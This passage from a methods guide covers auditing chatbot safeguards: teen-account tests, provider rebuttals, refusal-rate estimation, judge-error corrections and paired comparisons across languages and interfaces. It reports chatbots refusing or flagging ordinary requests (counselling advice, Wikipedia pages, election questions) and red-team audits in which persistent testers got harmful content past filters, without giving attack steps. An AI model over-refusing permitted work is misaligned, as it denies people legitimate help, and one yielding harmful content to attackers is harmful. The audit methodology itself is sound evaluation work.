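| OpenAI "may use signals" to predict that a user is under 18 | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in adult mode for seven days, even when testers gave their age as 13 | That giving an age of 13 is enough to switch an account within a week |

OpenAI and Common Sense Media disagreed most sharply over the alerts. When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment, it told Common Sense Media that a parent's and a teen's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. OpenAI later added this requirement to a help page. Common Sense Media then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. A missing alert can count as a failure of the system only on the accounts linked for longer, because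 alerts were not yet active on the others. Even one such failure would show that an explicit disclosure doesn't always produce an alert.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts appear to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teen writes. It received four alerts, two on each of two accounts that testers had used for weeks. But those accounts were on paid plans, whereas the new accounts that produced no alerts were free. The subscription, the linking time or the number of prompts could explain some of the difference. The missing alerts are solid evidence that coverage is incomplete, but much weaker evidence of how the alert system works.

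The test of crisis referrals was better protected against selective reporting. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a referral. After the launch, 26% of the responses to those 201 prompts mentioned no hotline, no named professional and no general medical resource. Each of these responses, about 52 in all, shows that ChatGPT can omit a referral that these experts consider necessary.

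### What providers reply

Providers often object that testers' prompts are unrealistic. OpenAI said that Common Sense Media's testing did not accurately reflect how its teen safeguards work in practice (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). If the objection is right, it undermines any estimate of how often ordinary users meet the problem, but not the claim that the failure occurred. For a filter meant to stop attackers, an unusual user may be the one who matters. Anthropic did not dispute GAO's basic point that a determined tester can obtain harmful content from an AI system.

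Realism matters more when a test relies on artificial scenarios to reveal the user's intentions. According to ASIS International, CCDH's researchers put clues such as racist remarks and anti-Semitic ideas into their prompts. Real attackers may give fewer clues, making their requests harder to recognise. In that respect, the scenarios could have made the chatbots look safer than they are.

Another common reply is that the tested model is out of date. Google told GAO that the tests had used earlier models, and both Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models after CCDH's report. Meta said that it had taken steps to address the problems. This reply limits both existence claims and rates to the version and date of the test, but it does not refute them or show that the new version is better. GAO's findings were at least five months old when they appeared, so anyone who wanted to know in November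 how the current chatbots would respond would have had to repeat the tests.

Providers may also say that the testers picked out the worst examples. This objection can defeat a claim about how often a filter fails, but it has little force against a claim that failures exist, because testers find failures by looking for them. By reporting three deficient responses in 325, OpenAI put the failures in proportion but also conceded that they occurred. Selection can still weaken an existence claim when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of responses as harmful, someone who searches 4,000 responses for the worst cases will collect many of those mistakes along with the real failures. A person should therefore check each published example.

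Common Sense Media found that the share of its test responses naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. OpenAI responded that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18 users. Both results can be true because they cover different conversations. OpenAI's data could show that the test overstates the problem for typical teenagers, but the missed referrals in the test transcripts would still be failures.

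Some replies do challenge the existence claim itself. One is that the tester had not met the conditions under which the safeguard works, as OpenAI argued about the linked accounts. Another is that the behaviour was intended. Common Sense Media objected that teens could leave Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers, during the hours a parent had set for it. OpenAI replied that it had designed the feature to be flexible. Both sides agree on what happened but disagree on whether it counts as a failure. According to the help page, the feature controls when new chats *start* in Study mode, so letting teens leave broke no published promise, although parents might reasonably have expected a lock.

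The age test raises a similar problem. OpenAI says its system can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age, and the testers used their adult accounts for seven days. Their result shows that the full teen protections don't start at once, but not that the system never recognises a 13-year-old.

Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings. That is not evidence that the findings are wrong, but a published failure is less convincing when outsiders cannot inspect it.

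### Making a single finding checkable

A flaw report is most useful when someone else can reconstruct the test. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, which matters because local laws differ. Most of the reporting systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

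The full transcript matters because earlier messages can affect a later answer. A screenshot of the last exchange may omit the reason for a refusal, or the many refusals that came before a failure. Testers should save the conversation as it happens, since GAO found that parts of a chat history can disappear the next day. They should also report how many other conversations they tried, so readers can judge how hard the failure was to find.

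Common Sense Media's captions are a good example of how to record the account used in a test. They typically list the plan, the registered age, whether memory and the sensitive-content setting were on, and the date of the test. They omit the underlying model, which makes it harder for OpenAI or anyone else to tell whether a later update fixed the problem.

Repeat runs help to distinguish a stable failure from a rare one. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt. A report that a failure occurred in three of three new conversations is much more useful to a provider than a report that it occurred once, although neither gives a reliable estimate of the failure rate. If the failure doesn't recur in later runs, it still happened, but the transcript becomes the main evidence for it, so the transcript's authenticity matters more.

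An auditor can usually publish a wrongly refused question in full, because the question is harmless. Publishing a dangerous answer could help someone cause harm, so claims of under-blocking are often harder for the public to check. As a reasonable compromise, auditors can say what they left out and why, have independent experts assess it, and give the provider the complete record. ABC News reports that GAO redacted specific results and model information to prevent misuse and shared its findings with the companies on request.

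GAO did not match the letters to the companies, but readers still know that each of the named companies had at least one failure, because all four platforms gave usable information. If only three had done so, nobody outside GAO could have said which company had passed.

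## Estimating how often a filter blocks

A block rate is the number of blocked prompts divided by the number of prompts sent. It applies to the sampling frame the prompts came from, so "this chatbot blocks 3% of requests" means little unless the auditor specifies which requests were tested.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows how much the refusal rate depends on the request. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, gave ten models seven kinds of request about governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and poems about places that tolerate such criticism, and 34% about places that punish it. They refused 41% of requests for a yes-or-no opinion, and 92% to 94% of requests to justify or satirise violence against the authorities.

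Two of the seven kinds of request asked for critical material, three for opinions and two for violent content, giving an overall refusal rate of about 51%. With one kind of violent request instead of two, the rate would have been about 44%, even with the same models. The Board avoids this problem by reporting the three types separately. It also switched off the cloud services' extra content filters, so its figures measure the models' own refusals, not those of a complete deployed service.

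### Which population a frame speaks for

Benchmark prompts represent the cases their writers wanted to test, which are often deliberately hard. XSTest, which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to check refusal judges, has 450 prompts that mix unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. A filter that blocks 10% of those harmless prompts may block a far smaller share of the questions people normally ask.

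Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, ran three open-weight safety classifiers on 13 public datasets. On average, the classifiers wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless inputs and missed 46% to 59% of harmful ones. These averages come from collections of attacks and test cases, and would have differed with other datasets. Faulkner and colleagues explain that even a service's operator may not know its filter's error rate on real traffic, because privacy commitments can prevent staff from reading users' messages to check whether a block was correct.

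Public collections of real conversations reflect ordinary use more closely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested the open-weight model Beam and two others on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The testers sampled at random from English single-turn conversations, after removing exact duplicates and prompts over 5,000 words. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. WildChat's publishers had already removed toxic prompts, so these rates apply to fairly clean, one-message requests in English. In a separate test, Beam had complied less often with harmless requests on safety-related subjects. The WildChat result suggests that this pattern does not extend to general requests.

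A sample of real users' prompts is not necessarily representative. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found at least one refusal in 30.7% of 450 labelled WildChat conversations, more than ten times Beam's rate. The models were different, and this study counted conversations instead of single prompts. Its labelling rules also favoured conversations in which the model had not simply supplied a program, including refusals, so the 30.7% figure does not estimate how often programmers get refused.

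An audit that samples attacks estimates how a filter performs against people who are trying to get past it. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) held sustained conversations with four consumer chatbots about harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. Roughly one in three attacks ended with the chatbot producing harmful content or helping to produce it. This is an under-blocking rate for persistent attackers who use the same methods.

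### Therapy sessions and television scripts

In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three moderation classifiers on 258 transcripts of real counselling conversations between people. The researchers who originally collected the transcripts had rated 154 as high-quality counselling and 104 as low-quality. Kim's team ran each classifier five times on every transcript and took the majority verdict. They counted a transcript as flagged if any part of it triggered any harm category.

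OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 2%, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell into its "Specialized Advice" category, which treats specialised financial, medical or legal advice as unsafe, and counsellors routinely give advice. Without that category, Llama Guard's rate would drop to roughly 3%, so most of the gap between the classifiers comes from differences in what their policies forbid.

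A low flag rate can also mean that a classifier misses harmful content. Two annotators labelled the transcripts, and Kim and colleagues measured each classifier's recall, the share of cases labelled harmful that it flagged. Recall was 0.09 for OpenAI's endpoint, 0.03 for ShieldGemma and 0.34 for Llama Guard. How serious these misses are depends on what the annotators labelled, which the paper describes in two ways. If they applied OpenAI's harm categories, OpenAI's endpoint missed most of what its policy covers. If they marked toxic or inappropriate remarks by therapists, a classifier could follow its policy perfectly and still miss such remarks.

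The labels are also uncertain. On the first 25 transcripts, the annotators' agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then discussed the criteria and divided up the remaining transcripts, so only one person labelled each of those.

These rates apply to conversations with human counsellors, from a collection where four in ten sessions were poor. People may write differently to a chatbot, and the chatbot's filter may differ from these classifiers.

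An older audit shows how the unit of counting changes a rate. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT’s Content Moderation Guardrails*, collected 3,309 synopses of episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular US television shows. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a script from each synopsis and ran the scripts through the moderation endpoint of the time. The models and the endpoint are long out of date, so the percentages are of historical interest:

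| Unit counted | Flagged, GPT-3.5 | Flagged, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 18.6% | 17.2% |
| Episodes with at least one flagged script | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Shows with at least one flagged episode | 96% | 90% |

All three rows describe the same experiment. GPT-3.5 wrote two scripts per synopsis and GPT-4 only one, so each GPT-3.5 episode had twice as many chances to be flagged. This inflates the gap in the episode row, where GPT-4 looks much better than GPT-3.5. The script row, which doesn't have this problem, shows a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

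The endpoint flagged 69.1% of 81 real scripts from the same shows. Length may account for part of this, because a longer text contains more passages that could trigger a flag. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the generated ones averaged 576 in the pilot that Mahomed and colleagues used to choose their prompt.

### AI Watchman and the meaning of "refusal"

Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman to run their Wikipedia tests at regular intervals. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. For each topic they collected about ten Wikipedia pages, checked their relevance by hand and fixed the version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results. Many pages belonged to more than one topic, so the final set had 3,121 different pages.

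The system asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page and sent the text alone to OpenAI's moderation endpoint. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the requests and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, while the endpoint flagged 2.4%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Violence was the reason for 81.5% of the endpoint's flags. The flagged text included a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

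The denominator for a full run is 3,774 results, which is more than the number of pages, probably because a page listed under two topics counts twice. If so, a refused page with several topics would affect the rate more than a refused page with one.

To identify refusals, the team read the responses from each model's first run and listed phrases such as "I can't repeat". A later response counted as a refusal if it contained one of these phrases or a particular error message. The lists caught every refusal in the first runs, but a model can later word its refusals differently. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, the team needed an almost entirely new list.

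GPT-4.1 often refused to repeat a page, citing its length. From mid-August 2025, the system retried after such a refusal with only the first 19,000 characters of the page, about the median length. If the model refused again, that refusal counted towards the rate. Length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's.

Leaving these out changes the comparison:

- GPT-4.1: 3.9% × (1 − 0.698) ≈ 1.2%
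- GPT-5: 1.2% × (1 − 0.052) ≈ 1.1%

GPT-4.1's rate is more than three times GPT-5's when length refusals are included, but almost the same when they are excluded. The calculation is rough because the overall rates and the shares cover different periods, and GPT-4.1's rate ranged from 3.6% to 5.1% across individual runs.

Dai and colleagues counted length refusals because they doubted the stated reason. Their requests stayed within the API's limits, and GPT-4.1 repeated many pages longer than ones it refused for length. For example, it refused the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China as too long but repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Length alone therefore did not determine the outcome, but it may still have mattered, because long pages could have a higher chance of refusal and some pages did get through once the system had shortened them. An auditor measuring how often users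 fail to get the text should count length refusals, while one measuring how often a safety filter blocks should report the rate with and without them.

AI Watchman's rate leaves out soft moderation, such as summarising a page, removing parts of it or stopping partway through. GPT-5 removed passages more often than the other models, so some of its apparent improvement may come from refusals that the phrase list doesn't detect.

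The Oversight Board used a different definition of refusal, which included giving arguments for both sides when asked for a yes or no, and writing a satirical poem without any criticism in it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts "pivots" separately from refusals. GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly twice as often as Beam (4.3% against 2.3%), but with pivots included the ratio falls to about 1.4 (4.8% against 3.4%).

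### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Even with a clear definition, the judge makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate mixes real refusals that the judge caught with ordinary responses that it mislabelled:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

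Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% labels 4% of responses as refusals. The true rate is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.88, or about 2.3%. Of 10,000 responses, about 227 would be real refusals, and the judge would catch about 205 of them. It would also mislabel 2% of the other 9,773 responses as refusals, which adds about 195. Almost half of the 400 responses labeled as refusals would therefore be mislabeled, even though the judge labels about 98% of all responses correctly.

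This error especially affects low rates because there are so many ordinary responses to mislabel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out. For the judge in the example, that rate is about 17%. The observed rate is too high on average when the true rate is below this point, and too low when it is above. Most of the over-blocking rates in this section are well below 17%.

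To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the auditor has people label a sample of responses and compares their labels with the judge's. The Oversight Board did this with 390 responses. Its automated judge correctly labelled 201 of 206 refusals, a sensitivity of 97.6%, and 179 of 184 other responses, a specificity of 97.3%. The correction lowers the Board's published rates from 14% to about 12% and from 34% to about 33%, so the gap between permissive and restrictive places widens slightly.

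The same data show a weakness in the correction. The judge found no refusals among Grok 4 Fast's responses to roughly 400 requests for critical flyers and poems. With a specificity of 97.3%, it should have mislabelled about 11 of those responses as refusals. Its specificity for them must therefore have been higher than the overall figure, and correcting with the overall figure would give Grok a negative refusal rate. The Board used a separate classifier for each of its seven kinds of request, and some may have been more accurate than others. Ideally, an auditor would measure the judge's accuracy for each kind of request.

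The measured accuracy also depends on which human-labelled responses the auditor uses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested two methods on XSTest responses that all three annotators had labelled the same way. Phrase matching agreed with the annotators on 90.0% of these responses, and a classifier called WildGuard agreed on 96.3%. WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5% when the test also included disputed responses, using the majority label.

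The correction adds uncertainty because the auditor only estimates the judge's accuracy. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. Suppose that, in the example above with 3,000 test responses, the auditor measured sensitivity on 100 real refusals and specificity on 200 non-refusals. The 95% interval for the true rate would then run from 0% to about 4.3%. With 2,000 non-refusals instead of 200, it would narrow to about 1.2% to 3.4%. When refusals are rare, hand-labelling more non-refusals can therefore help more than testing more prompts.

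A poor judge can make the correction useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the corrected rate becomes unstable when the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, the denominator is 0.1, and an error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate.

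### Sampling error and repeated runs

The measured block rate varies slightly from one sample of prompts to the next, and a 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If auditors drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the frame's true rate. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of prompts. This formula works badly when there are few blocks. A simple remedy is to add two blocked and two unblocked prompts to the data before applying it, a method Lee and colleagues adapt for their own intervals.

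| Prompts sent | Blocked | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 1.3% to 10.3% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 2.9% to 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 3.6% to 4.4% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many prompts. The 2% that OpenAI's endpoint flagged in the therapy audit is about five of 258 transcripts, which gives an interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.6%. That would be the uncertainty if the transcripts were a random sample of similar counselling sessions. (An audit with no blocks at all needs a different calculation.)

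A larger sample reduces only sampling error, which is about 0.1 percentage points either way for Beam's 2.3% on 100,000 prompts. If the testers had overestimated their judge's specificity by 1 percentage point, the corrected rate would be off by about 1 point. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of sampling frame. AI Watchman tested every page in its collection, so its rates for those pages have no sampling error. Estimating rates for Wikipedia as a whole would require a random sample of pages and an interval.

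The formula also assumes that results are independent, but repeated runs of the same prompt are not. The Oversight Board collected 13,524 responses by sending 280 different prompts to each of ten models five times. For critical material about restrictive places, each model received 40 prompts and produced about 200 responses. Gemini 3 Pro refused in 30% of its responses. Treating the 200 responses as independent gives an interval of 24% to 37%. If the five runs of a prompt always agreed, there would be only 40 independent results, and the interval would be 18% to 46%.

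The truth usually lies between these extremes. Statisticians describe how similar the runs of a prompt are with a correlation, ρ, between 0 and 1. With m runs per prompt, the total number of responses is worth

responses / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 200 responses are worth about 67. Gemini's correlation was probably high for some requests: it refused all five requests for a flyer against Cambodia's king and fulfilled all five for one against Turkey's president. The Board analysed its results with mixed models, a type of regression that can allow for such grouping, and it cautions that it used only a small number of prompts.

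Results from real users can also be correlated, because one person may ask many similar questions. In the WildChat programming study, 36.0% of conversations with GPT-3.5 contained a refusal, compared with 27.2% for GPT-4. The difference was just significant in a standard test (p = 0.049), but not when the researchers grouped conversations from the same internet address (p = 0.079). *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* does not interpret the difference further.

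Repeats still show how consistently the filter treats a given prompt, but the auditor has to decide how to combine them. If a filter blocks every prompt at random 30% of the time and an auditor runs each prompt five times, the average block rate over all runs is about 30%. Under a majority vote, as in the therapy audit, only about 16% of prompts count as blocked. If one blocked run is enough to count a prompt as blocked, about 83% do. The average estimates how often a user who asks once gets blocked, which is usually what people mean by a block rate.

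An auditor can combine all these sources of uncertainty with a bootstrap, which simulates many repetitions of the study from its own data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers make similar points, with an AI model as the judge. In a version for filter audits, each round would draw prompts at random from the tested set, allowing repeats and keeping all runs of a prompt together. It would then draw new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the uncertainty in each, and calculate the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 rounds would form the interval. The method still assumes that the judge is equally accurate throughout the data, which the Board's results for Grok contradict.

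## Comparing languages, groups and interfaces

A block rate describes one service under one set of conditions. Many audits go further and compare rates: a chatbot refuses more often in English than in German, or more often on its web page than through its API. Reports tend to call such findings "inconsistency", but the word covers three different things:

- The service treats the same prompt differently on different runs. An auditor can show this by repeating the prompt.
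- The service treats equivalent prompts differently, for example a question and its translation. Showing this takes a comparison in which nothing else differs.
- The service departs from its provider's stated policy. Showing this takes a policy clear enough to break.

Suppose a provider promises that its chatbot will answer questions about election dates. If the chatbot always answers in English and always refuses in German, its behavior is consistent within each language, but German speakers get different treatment and the provider has broken its promise to them. If the chatbot always refuses in both languages, speakers of both get the same treatment, but the provider has still broken its promise.

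Randomness can also look like unequal treatment. If a filter blocks a question 30% of the time in each of two languages, an auditor who asks once in each language will get different results 42% of the time.

### Paired tests

In a paired design, the auditor sends every prompt under both conditions and compares the results prompt by prompt, so differences in topic or difficulty can't explain a gap in the results.

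Suppose an auditor sends 100 questions to each of two chatbots, on the web page and through the API. Both chatbots block 40 questions on the web page and 31 through the API (the numbers are invented):

| Result for each question | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked both ways | 31 | 26 |
| Blocked only on the web page | 9 | 14 |
| Blocked only through the API | 0 | 5 |
| Answered both ways | 60 | 55 |

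The test uses only the questions that gave different results on the two interfaces, because the others don't indicate which interface is stricter. If neither were stricter, each of these questions would be equally likely to make either interface look stricter. The chance that all nine of chatbot A's questions would favor the same interface is then 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. For chatbot B, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 is about 0.06. The same 9-point gap is therefore strong evidence of a difference between interfaces for chatbot A, but weak evidence for chatbot B.

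This is an exact McNemar test. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared only the totals, 40% and 31%, would get a p-value of about 0.18 for both chatbots. Audits should therefore publish how the pairs split as well as the two rates.

### The web page against the API

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (*Dual Standards*, 2026) used a paired design to compare interfaces. They wrote 100 prompts on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects, such as "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" During one week in October 2025, they sent each prompt once through each interface of Gemini and ChatGPT. The web pages were hard to automate, so a researcher pasted in the prompts by hand.

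Two of the researchers then compared each pair of answers and decided together which was more restricted. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the same pairs. The table leaves out pairs that a judge considered equally restricted or not restricted at all:

| Judge | Gemini: web stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
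| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

GPT-4o's figures of 18% on the web and 9% and 13% through the API are the shares of pairs in which it rated one answer more restricted than the other. The paper's abstract presents them as moderation rates, but GPT-4o rated the two Gemini answers equally restricted in another 66 pairs, which means it classed far more than 18% of Gemini's web answers as restricted.

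In a paired test, GPT-4o's verdicts are weak evidence of a difference for Gemini (p ≈ 0.12) and ChatGPT (p ≈ 0.47). The researchers' own verdicts are even weaker evidence. Only Claude's splits are too uneven to be plausibly due to chance.

### How far the judges agreed

The percentage of cases in which two judges agree can be misleading, because judges who both favour the same verdict will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

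kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce.

For ChatGPT, the researchers and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 47 of the 100 pairs. The researchers chose "equally restricted" for 57% of pairs and GPT-4o chose it for 56%, so by chance they would both choose it for about 32% of pairs (0.57 × 0.56). Adding the other three possible verdicts brings chance agreement to about 37.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.47 − 0.377) / (1 − 0.377), or about 0.15.

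Kappa between the researchers and the AI judges ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 on which answer was more restricted. On the simpler question of whether the two answers were similar, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.30. The researchers and GPT-4o agreed on this question for 67% of ChatGPT's pairs, but kappa was only 0.04 because chance would have produced almost as much agreement.

Lipphardt and colleagues examined the cases where judges disagreed most. In 54% of them, the answer gave real information along with cautions, and the judges differed on whether the cautions counted as moderation. In another 43%, the answer was indirect. The judges therefore seem to have applied different definitions of moderation.

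### Direction and size

All three judges found the web page stricter more often than the API for both chatbots, by ratios ranging from 1.4 to 1 up to 15.6 to 1. The direction of the gap may be reliable even if its size is not, but the judges' agreement is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be, because they assessed the same answers and a shared bias would push all their verdicts in the same direction.

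The instructions for the AI judges have a space for a label on each answer, so the labels probably showed which answer came from the web page. Suppose the two interfaces are equally strict, and a judge correctly calls 80 of 100 pairs ties but rates the web page as stricter in the other 20 because it is biased toward seeing consumer products as more cautious. The split would be 20 to 0, with a p-value of about 0.000002. Adding more pairs would make this false difference look more certain.

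To prevent bias in the judge, auditors can hide the labels and shuffle the order of the answers. They can also test the judge by giving it two API answers, one of them labelled as coming from the web page. Over many such pairs, an unbiased judge would favour neither label.

The study had a fourth judge that could not have known the source from a label. This was a classifier that reads one answer at a time and marks it as moderated or unmoderated. It marked 82% of web answers and 58% of API answers as moderated, which seems to confirm the gap. But these figures combine two opposite results:

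| | Web page | API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 89% |
| ChatGPT | 86% | 26% |

For ChatGPT, all four judges found the web page stricter. For Gemini, the classifier found the API stricter, so even the direction is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much information users of ChatGPT lost. ChatGPT's web answers averaged 2,752 characters and its API answers 1,389, so the web answers had more room for both facts and warnings. Claude and the classifier may have been responding to added caution in answers that were otherwise more complete.

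The interfaces differed in other ways too. The researchers put the same short instruction before every statement, but typed it into the chat on the web page and sent it as a system instruction through the API. The provider may also use different model settings or hidden instructions on its web page. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the cause, yet they conclude that the companies apply different moderation policies. Their results support a difference in how ChatGPT answers, but that difference may not come from policy.

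An older audit found a much clearer gap with far fewer prompts. *Chatbots*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, describes tests for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. In April 2024, Gemini's web version refused all ten of their English prompts about election campaigns. In July, three Gemini models accessed through the API refused none of the same prompts. A split of 10 to 0 has a p-value of about 0.002. Google could have changed the web version between the tests, but in July the web version still refused 98 of 100 other election questions. The web refusals used a standard message, so the judges had little to disagree about.

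### Election questions in ten languages

Romano and colleagues also compared how Microsoft's Copilot handled different languages. They wrote 100 questions that voters might ask, half about the 2024 European Parliament elections and half about the US presidential election. Native speakers checked machine translations of the questions into nine other languages. In July 2024, the team sent Copilot every version twice from Dutch internet addresses.

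Copilot refused 90% of the European questions in English, 80% in Polish, 58% in Spanish and 28% in German. The published report does not show how many questions Copilot refused in one language but not another, but the gap between English and German is large enough to be statistically significant even under the least favourable split. If the rates correspond to 45 of the 50 questions in English and 14 in German, Copilot refused at most 36 questions only in English and five only in German, and even that split has a p-value below one in a million.

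A translator's choice of words might explain part of the 62-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. When the researchers used different names for the same election, Copilot's refusal rate varied by up to 19 percentage points.

The evidence for a difference between the two elections is weaker. Twenty of the questions had matching European and US versions. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the audit, reports that in Dutch, Copilot refused 25% of the European versions (five questions) and 45% of the US versions (nine questions). Even if Copilot refused the same five questions in both versions, leaving four that it refused only in the US version, the p-value would be 0.125.

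Italian had a larger gap, with 19 refusals for the European versions and about 10 for the US ones. Its p-value is between 0.004 and 0.012, depending on how the pairs split. But Italian was one of ten languages compared. If Copilot treated the elections alike in every language, and the ten tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.04 to 0.12 for Italian. Spanish had a 39-point gap in the other direction, so the differences are probably not all due to chance, but they don't show that Copilot generally refused more often for one election than the other.

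About three months after the main test, Stanusch and colleagues repeated the European questions in four languages and report that Copilot's refusal rate had fallen to roughly 30% in all of them, including English and Polish. Copilot now treated these languages much more alike, but it did so by answering far more questions.

Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the questions should have been refused. AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024), a summary of the audit, lists the low refusal rate in German as a shortcoming. The organisation sees refusal as protection against false information, and had seen ChatGPT wrongly state that no EU country makes voting compulsory. Researchers who see refusals as lost access to information would say that English speakers were treated worse, so we cannot tell from a difference in refusal rates alone which group is worse off.

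### Translations and prompt sets

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues treat refusals as restrictions on access in a much larger study, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive statements in 13 languages. They ran some models on their own computers and queried others through APIs, using VPNs to make the requests appear to come from 12 countries. They counted outright refusals (hard moderation) separately from soft moderation.

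| Prompt language | Hard moderation | Soft moderation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | about 9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |
| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |

Zulu had the highest total of any language and Portuguese the lowest, at 22.4%. German had the most outright refusals, so an auditor who counted only those would have concluded that German speakers were the most restricted.

The researchers wrote the statements in English and machine-translated them. They used DeepL where they could, because they considered it more accurate, and Google Translate for Zulu and four other languages. Translation quality could therefore vary by language. Native speakers reviewed the translations and made only minor edits, so gross errors are unlikely, but a correct translation can still sound ruder or more suspicious than the original.

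The definition of soft moderation is a bigger problem for the Zulu result because it includes irrelevant replies, requests for clarification and false information. A model that understands Zulu badly will produce more of all three, and the study would count them as moderation even if no filter had acted. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that limited training data makes models more cautious in Zulu, but it could also make them less competent. Lower competence is a less plausible explanation for the outright refusals in German.

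The judges may also be less accurate in some languages. The study's classifier detected soft moderation in 54% of all replies, while the two AI models used alongside it detected it in 16% and 17%. Two people checked more than 12,000 classifications and found that the classifier detected soft moderation correctly in 91% of cases, but that overall figure doesn't establish that it works equally well in Zulu.

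To measure the effect of translation, researchers can have two people independently translate the same statements into Zulu. If the two Zulu versions produce rates as far apart as those for Zulu and German, the gap between Zulu and German is not evidence of a difference between the languages. Researchers could also translate statements originally written in Zulu into English, so that English isn't always the source language.

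Some of the study's other comparisons use different statements. Each country had its own set about its politics, religion and customs, and there was also a shared set of general statements. Models restricted about 56% of answers to the shared set, a higher share than for any country's set. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models may be more cautious when a statement has no clear cultural context.

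A simpler explanation is the mix of subjects. The shared set contains almost all the "miscellaneous" statements, such as questions about making bombs. Across the whole study, models restricted 70% of answers on miscellaneous statements, 53% on hate speech, 42% on sexuality, 17% on politics and 13% on religion. The shared set covers all of these categories except politics, so weighting its four categories equally would give an average of about 45%. A country set with only politics, religion and sexuality, weighted the same way, would average about 24%. The mix alone could therefore account for much of the difference.

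### Comparing places through a VPN

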